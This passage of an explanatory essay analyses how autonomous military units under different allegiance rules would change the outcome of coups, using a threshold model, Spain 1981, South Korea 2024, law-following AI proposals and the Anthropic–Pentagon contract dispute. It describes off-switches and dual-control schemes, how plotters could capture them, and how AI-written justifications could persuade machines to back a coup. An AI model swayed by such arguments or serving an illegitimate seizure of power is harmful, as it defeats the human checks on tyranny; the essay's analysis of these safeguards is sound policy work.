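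Armies may also keep the autonomous share small, as they have so far. With 5 machine units in 100 and equal stakes, the threshold is 47.5 if the machines back the government and 52.5 if they obey the plotters, so they would change the result only in a very close contest. The war in Ukraine has pushed armies to use more robots, but mainly to carry supplies and the wounded. Forethought thinks competition between states will eventually stop armies from keeping the share small. It would also matter where the machines were. If only 15 of an army's 100 units could reach the capital on the first night, and all 5 machine units were among them, machines would make up a third of that force.

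## What would different obedience rules for autonomous forces do in a coup?

No simple allegiance rule protects lawful governments, stops self-coups and also lets soldiers remove a dictator. Machines that obey the incumbent defend good and bad rulers alike. Machines that follow the law could stop a self-coup, but they would have to settle constitutional questions within an hour or two. Machines that stand aside leave the outcome to human soldiers, which is dangerous for a government that was relying on the machines.

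### Who gains from each rule

| Allegiance rule | Coup against a lawful government | Self-coup | Removal of a dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the incumbent | Helps the government | Helps the leader | Helps the dictator |
| Obey whoever holds the controls | Helps the government until plotters capture the controls | Usually helps the leader, who already holds them | Helps the dictator until plotters capture the controls |
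| Obey the law as the system reads it | Helps the government | Helps parliament and the courts, if the system agrees with them | Usually helps the dictator, who writes the law |
| Take no part while command is disputed | Helps whichever side relied less on machines | Helps parliament, if the machines stop in time | Helps the plotters, if the dictator relied on machines |

Officers can predict autonomous forces most easily if the forces obey the incumbent, so this rule should deter coups well. But in Niger, forces that followed it would have defended President Bazoum in 2023 and then, in 2026, the general who had overthrown him.

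Machines that obey whoever holds the controls might change sides twice in one night, so officers would learn little from seeing them guard a ministry.

A rule of obeying the law works poorly when the aim is to remove a dictator. Hitler was Germany's head of state under laws that his own government had passed, so machines that followed those laws in July 1944 would have defended him against the officers who tried to kill him.

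### When the machines stand aside

Suppose again that 30 of an army's 100 units are machines, and that officers have as much to gain as to lose. If the machines on both sides stand aside, only the 70 human-led units count. The ordinary formula, θ* = b/(b + k) = 0.5, applies to those 70, so the coup wins if it needs fewer than half of them. The committed share m no longer appears in the formula.

But the number of the 70 human-led units that a coup needs can depend on which side's machines stand aside. In the earlier formulas, the incumbent's machines counted only as units that would not join the coup. If they also fight, the plotters need extra units to beat them, say one for each machine unit. Suppose a coup would need 30 human-led units if there were no machines. With 15 machine units on each side, the machines cancel out, so the coup still needs 30 of the 70 whether the machines fight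 or stand aside, and it wins in both cases.

Now suppose all 30 machine units were guarding the president. While they fight, the plotters need 60 of the 70 human-led units, or 86 per cent, so nobody joins. If the machines stand aside, the plotters need only 30, or 43 per cent, and the coup wins. The rule removes most of the president's defence just as the attack begins. Plotters could create the dispute that makes the machines stop by seizing a headquarters and issuing rival orders.

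The rule has the opposite effect if the machines belong to the plotters. A coup that needs 40 human-led units without machine support would need only 10 if 30 machine units fought for it. If those machines stand aside, the coup needs 40 of the 70 human-led units, or 57 per cent, and fails.

Forethought tentatively suggests a permanent version of this rule. Fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens, and only the human army would deal with a human insurrection. This is safer for a government than a rule that takes effect only during a dispute, because the government would know in advance that it needed human guards. But the rule has exceptions for foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, so a leader might try to describe his opponents as one or the other.

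Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement. In a coup, it could stop machines that plotters had captured, but plotters who captured the switch could shut down the government's machines. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes another arrangement, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another company's AI can shut the robot down. Plotters would then have to corrupt both AIs to use the robot, but only one to disable it.

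### Replacing people who can refuse

Like Forethought, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a ruler's need for many people's cooperation as a significant safeguard against tyranny. Officials who break the law also risk prison. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that is loyal to its superior but has no commitment to the law, and so would obey the law only when breaking it might get that superior into trouble.

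Suppose an illegal order has to pass through five officers, and each has a four-in-five chance of passing it on. The order reaches the troops about one time in three. If four of the officers are replaced by machines that always pass orders on, it gets through four times in five. In Seoul in 2024, officers below the generals put up this kind of resistance to the order to remove lawmakers.

O'Keefe and colleagues want machines that would also refuse illegal orders. They argue that the law should bar AI agents from certain government roles unless they demonstrably follow the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that officials should verify this, including how the agents respond to instructions to break the law, before giving them any government power.

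Anthropic's 2026 "constitution", which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar approach. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This would deny Claude's help to plotters and to a leader attempting a self-coup, but it would not by itself defend the government.

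Machines that refuse illegal orders could be a stronger check than human officers, because copies of one system all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose a self-coup needs 10 of the 30 units near the capital. If each unit's human commander independently has a 50 per cent chance of obeying, at least 10 will obey about 98 per cent of the time. If the units are copies of one system with a 90 per cent chance of recognising the order as illegal, they will all refuse and the self-coup will fail 90 per cent of the time.

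In the remaining case, however, all 30 units obey. An argument that misleads one copy would probably mislead the others, and Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade the machines to support a coup. It is also unclear whether anyone can build machines that reliably follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines that technical question and the proposal's legal basis.

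### Reading the law during a coup

A law-following machine needs a way to decide what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a system relying on its own judgement might reach very unusual conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so there may be little to base a prediction on.

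The prediction would also have to leave out improper influences. A system should not treat an act as legal just because someone could bribe the judge or the president could grant a pardon. In the AXRP interview, Davidson similarly suggests that machines could predict how supreme court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Without that condition, machines would join a coup whenever the judges supported it.

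A president's own legal opinions are a harder problem, because in the United States they can bind the executive branch. If machines had to accept them, a president could declare his self-coup lawful, and the law-following rule would amount to obeying the incumbent. If machines could reject those opinions, they could overrule an elected president on a disputed point of law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

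They also note that if a single judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every law-following system, people would put great pressure on judges. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. That would make it harder to take control of the machines through one court. But a panel would probably be too slow on the night of a coup, when the main military decisions may come within two or three hours.

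AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a different objection, that machines might enforce the law too well. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might prevent too much change. He added that no way of designing an automated army is neutral. Today a constitutional crisis can end in a struggle that nobody planned, but an automated army's design will determine in advance whom it supports, even if its builders never consider the question.

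Davidson tentatively suggests that machines instead weigh all the interests in a crisis and do what seems wisest. Such machines might help to remove a dictator whom law-following machines would protect. But they might deter very few coups, because officers could not predict which side the machines would take.

### Spain and South Korea under the four rules

The table shows what hypothetical autonomous units in each country's army would have had to establish under each rule, and by when.

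| Allegiance rule | Spain, 23 February 1981 | South Korea, 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the incumbent | Who could speak for a captive government, by 6:45 p.m. | That Yoon was president, at 10:30 p.m. |
| Obey whoever holds the controls | Who held the controls | Who held the controls |
| Obey the law | Whether the king could command the army without his ministers, by about 7 p.m. | Whether troops could stop parliament from voting, by about midnight |
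| Take no part while command is disputed | That Milans had no authority for his orders, by 6:45 p.m. | That anyone disputed Yoon's command, by about midnight |

In Spain's 1981 coup attempt, machines built to obey the incumbent would have had trouble determining whose orders to follow. Tejero held the whole cabinet at gunpoint from 6:23 p.m. and could have forced a minister to give orders. The machines would have had to reject those orders and later accept a temporary government, which officials formed at the king's request after Milans had already put tanks on the streets.

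If the machines had obeyed whoever held the controls, the outcome would have depended on where the controls were. With separate controls in each region, Milans would have commanded the machines in Valencia, while most of the others would have been under captains general who were waiting to see what happened. If the controls had been at army headquarters in Madrid, Armada, the deputy chief of staff, would have been in the same building as them for much of the evening.

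Law-following machines could easily have recognised that Tejero was acting illegally. The king's orders would have been harder to judge, because Spain's constitution normally requires a minister to countersign the king's official acts, and the ministers were hostages. A very strict system might therefore have ignored his orders, even though they did much to keep Madrid's troops out of the coup.

Machines that stood aside would have suited the Spanish government, because the plotters needed troops to move and the government mostly needed them to stay in barracks. But Milans did not acknowledge any dispute over his authority. He said he was keeping order until the king gave him instructions, so the machines would have had to check with the palace, as General Juste did. If they had waited for the king's message to all the captains general, they would have obeyed Milans until 10:35 p.m.

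In South Korea, nobody doubted who the president was, so machines that obeyed the incumbent would have cleared the chamber for Yoon. Machines that obeyed whoever held the controls would have done the same if his generals held them. If the colonels and battalion commanders who stalled had held the controls instead, the machines might have stopped too.

Law-following machines would have found it hard to judge whether Yoon's martial law decree was valid. The Constitutional Court did not remove him over it until April 2025, four months after he declared it. Deciding to refuse to enter the chamber would have been much easier, because troops who prevent a vote obstruct parliament's power to end martial law even if the decree is valid. This suggests that a narrow rule against obstructing parliament might work better in a crisis than a general instruction to follow the law.

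A rule that machines stand aside when command is disputed would probably have stopped them too late. No rival claimed to command the army when Yoon declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. The clearest sign of a dispute was parliament's vote shortly after one in the morning, and obedient machines could have cleared the chamber by then. A ban on firing at citizens would not have been enough either, because Yoon wanted the lawmakers carried out, which machines could have done without firing.

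### Who sets the rule?

A government that sets the allegiance rule can usually change it. If a president can replace the machines' instructions in an evening, he in practice controls even machines that follow the law. The rule would restrain him only if changing it took longer than a self-coup or required the consent of people he did not control.

Giving military commanders more say could bring back some of the people who might refuse orders. Forethought suggests putting small groups of machines under lower-ranking officers, so that a general would need those officers' cooperation to use a large force. In the model, those machines then count as ordinary human-led units, so m falls to zero and the threshold returns to 0.5. Forethought also suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of machines, possibly with a court able to veto them. Both arrangements could slow an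 army down in wartime, so commanders would have reasons to resist them.

AI companies have started to publish rules of their own. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct intended to keep humans in control of AI and to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Under the draft, models must put human control above finishing a task and must accept shutdown (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

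A rule that puts human control first addresses the danger of an AI system that nobody can stop, but it does not determine which side the system should obey in a coup, because both sides are human. Unless the rule also specifies who has authority when people disagree, the system may end up obeying whoever holds the controls.

Company rules also raise the question of who controls the company. An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. Forethought, however, sees contracts between suppliers and governments as a useful check because a government can't change their terms on its own.

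The Pentagon and Anthropic have been fighting over this kind of check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

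On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that the majority found that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. At the hearing, one judge in the majority had worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and the other had called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

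The ruling may still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August a California court set aside a parallel designation made under a different law, and the judge called the government's record "slim" (Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

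Neither of Anthropic's limits covers whom a weapon should obey. But if every supplier refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, m would stay close to zero and armies would have little need for an allegiance rule. The phrase "any lawful use" leaves open who decides what is lawful. This may matter little in an ordinary year, when courts have time to correct mistakes, but in the first hours of a self-coup, the leader attempting it might be the one who decides.

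The case against letting suppliers decide is also serious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. The same uncertainty would affect a coup, because officers who thought a company could stop the machines would have to guess what its executives would do as well as their colleagues. A company that could stop weapons from carrying out a president's illegal order might also be able to block a lawful one, or make the weapons obey somebody else.
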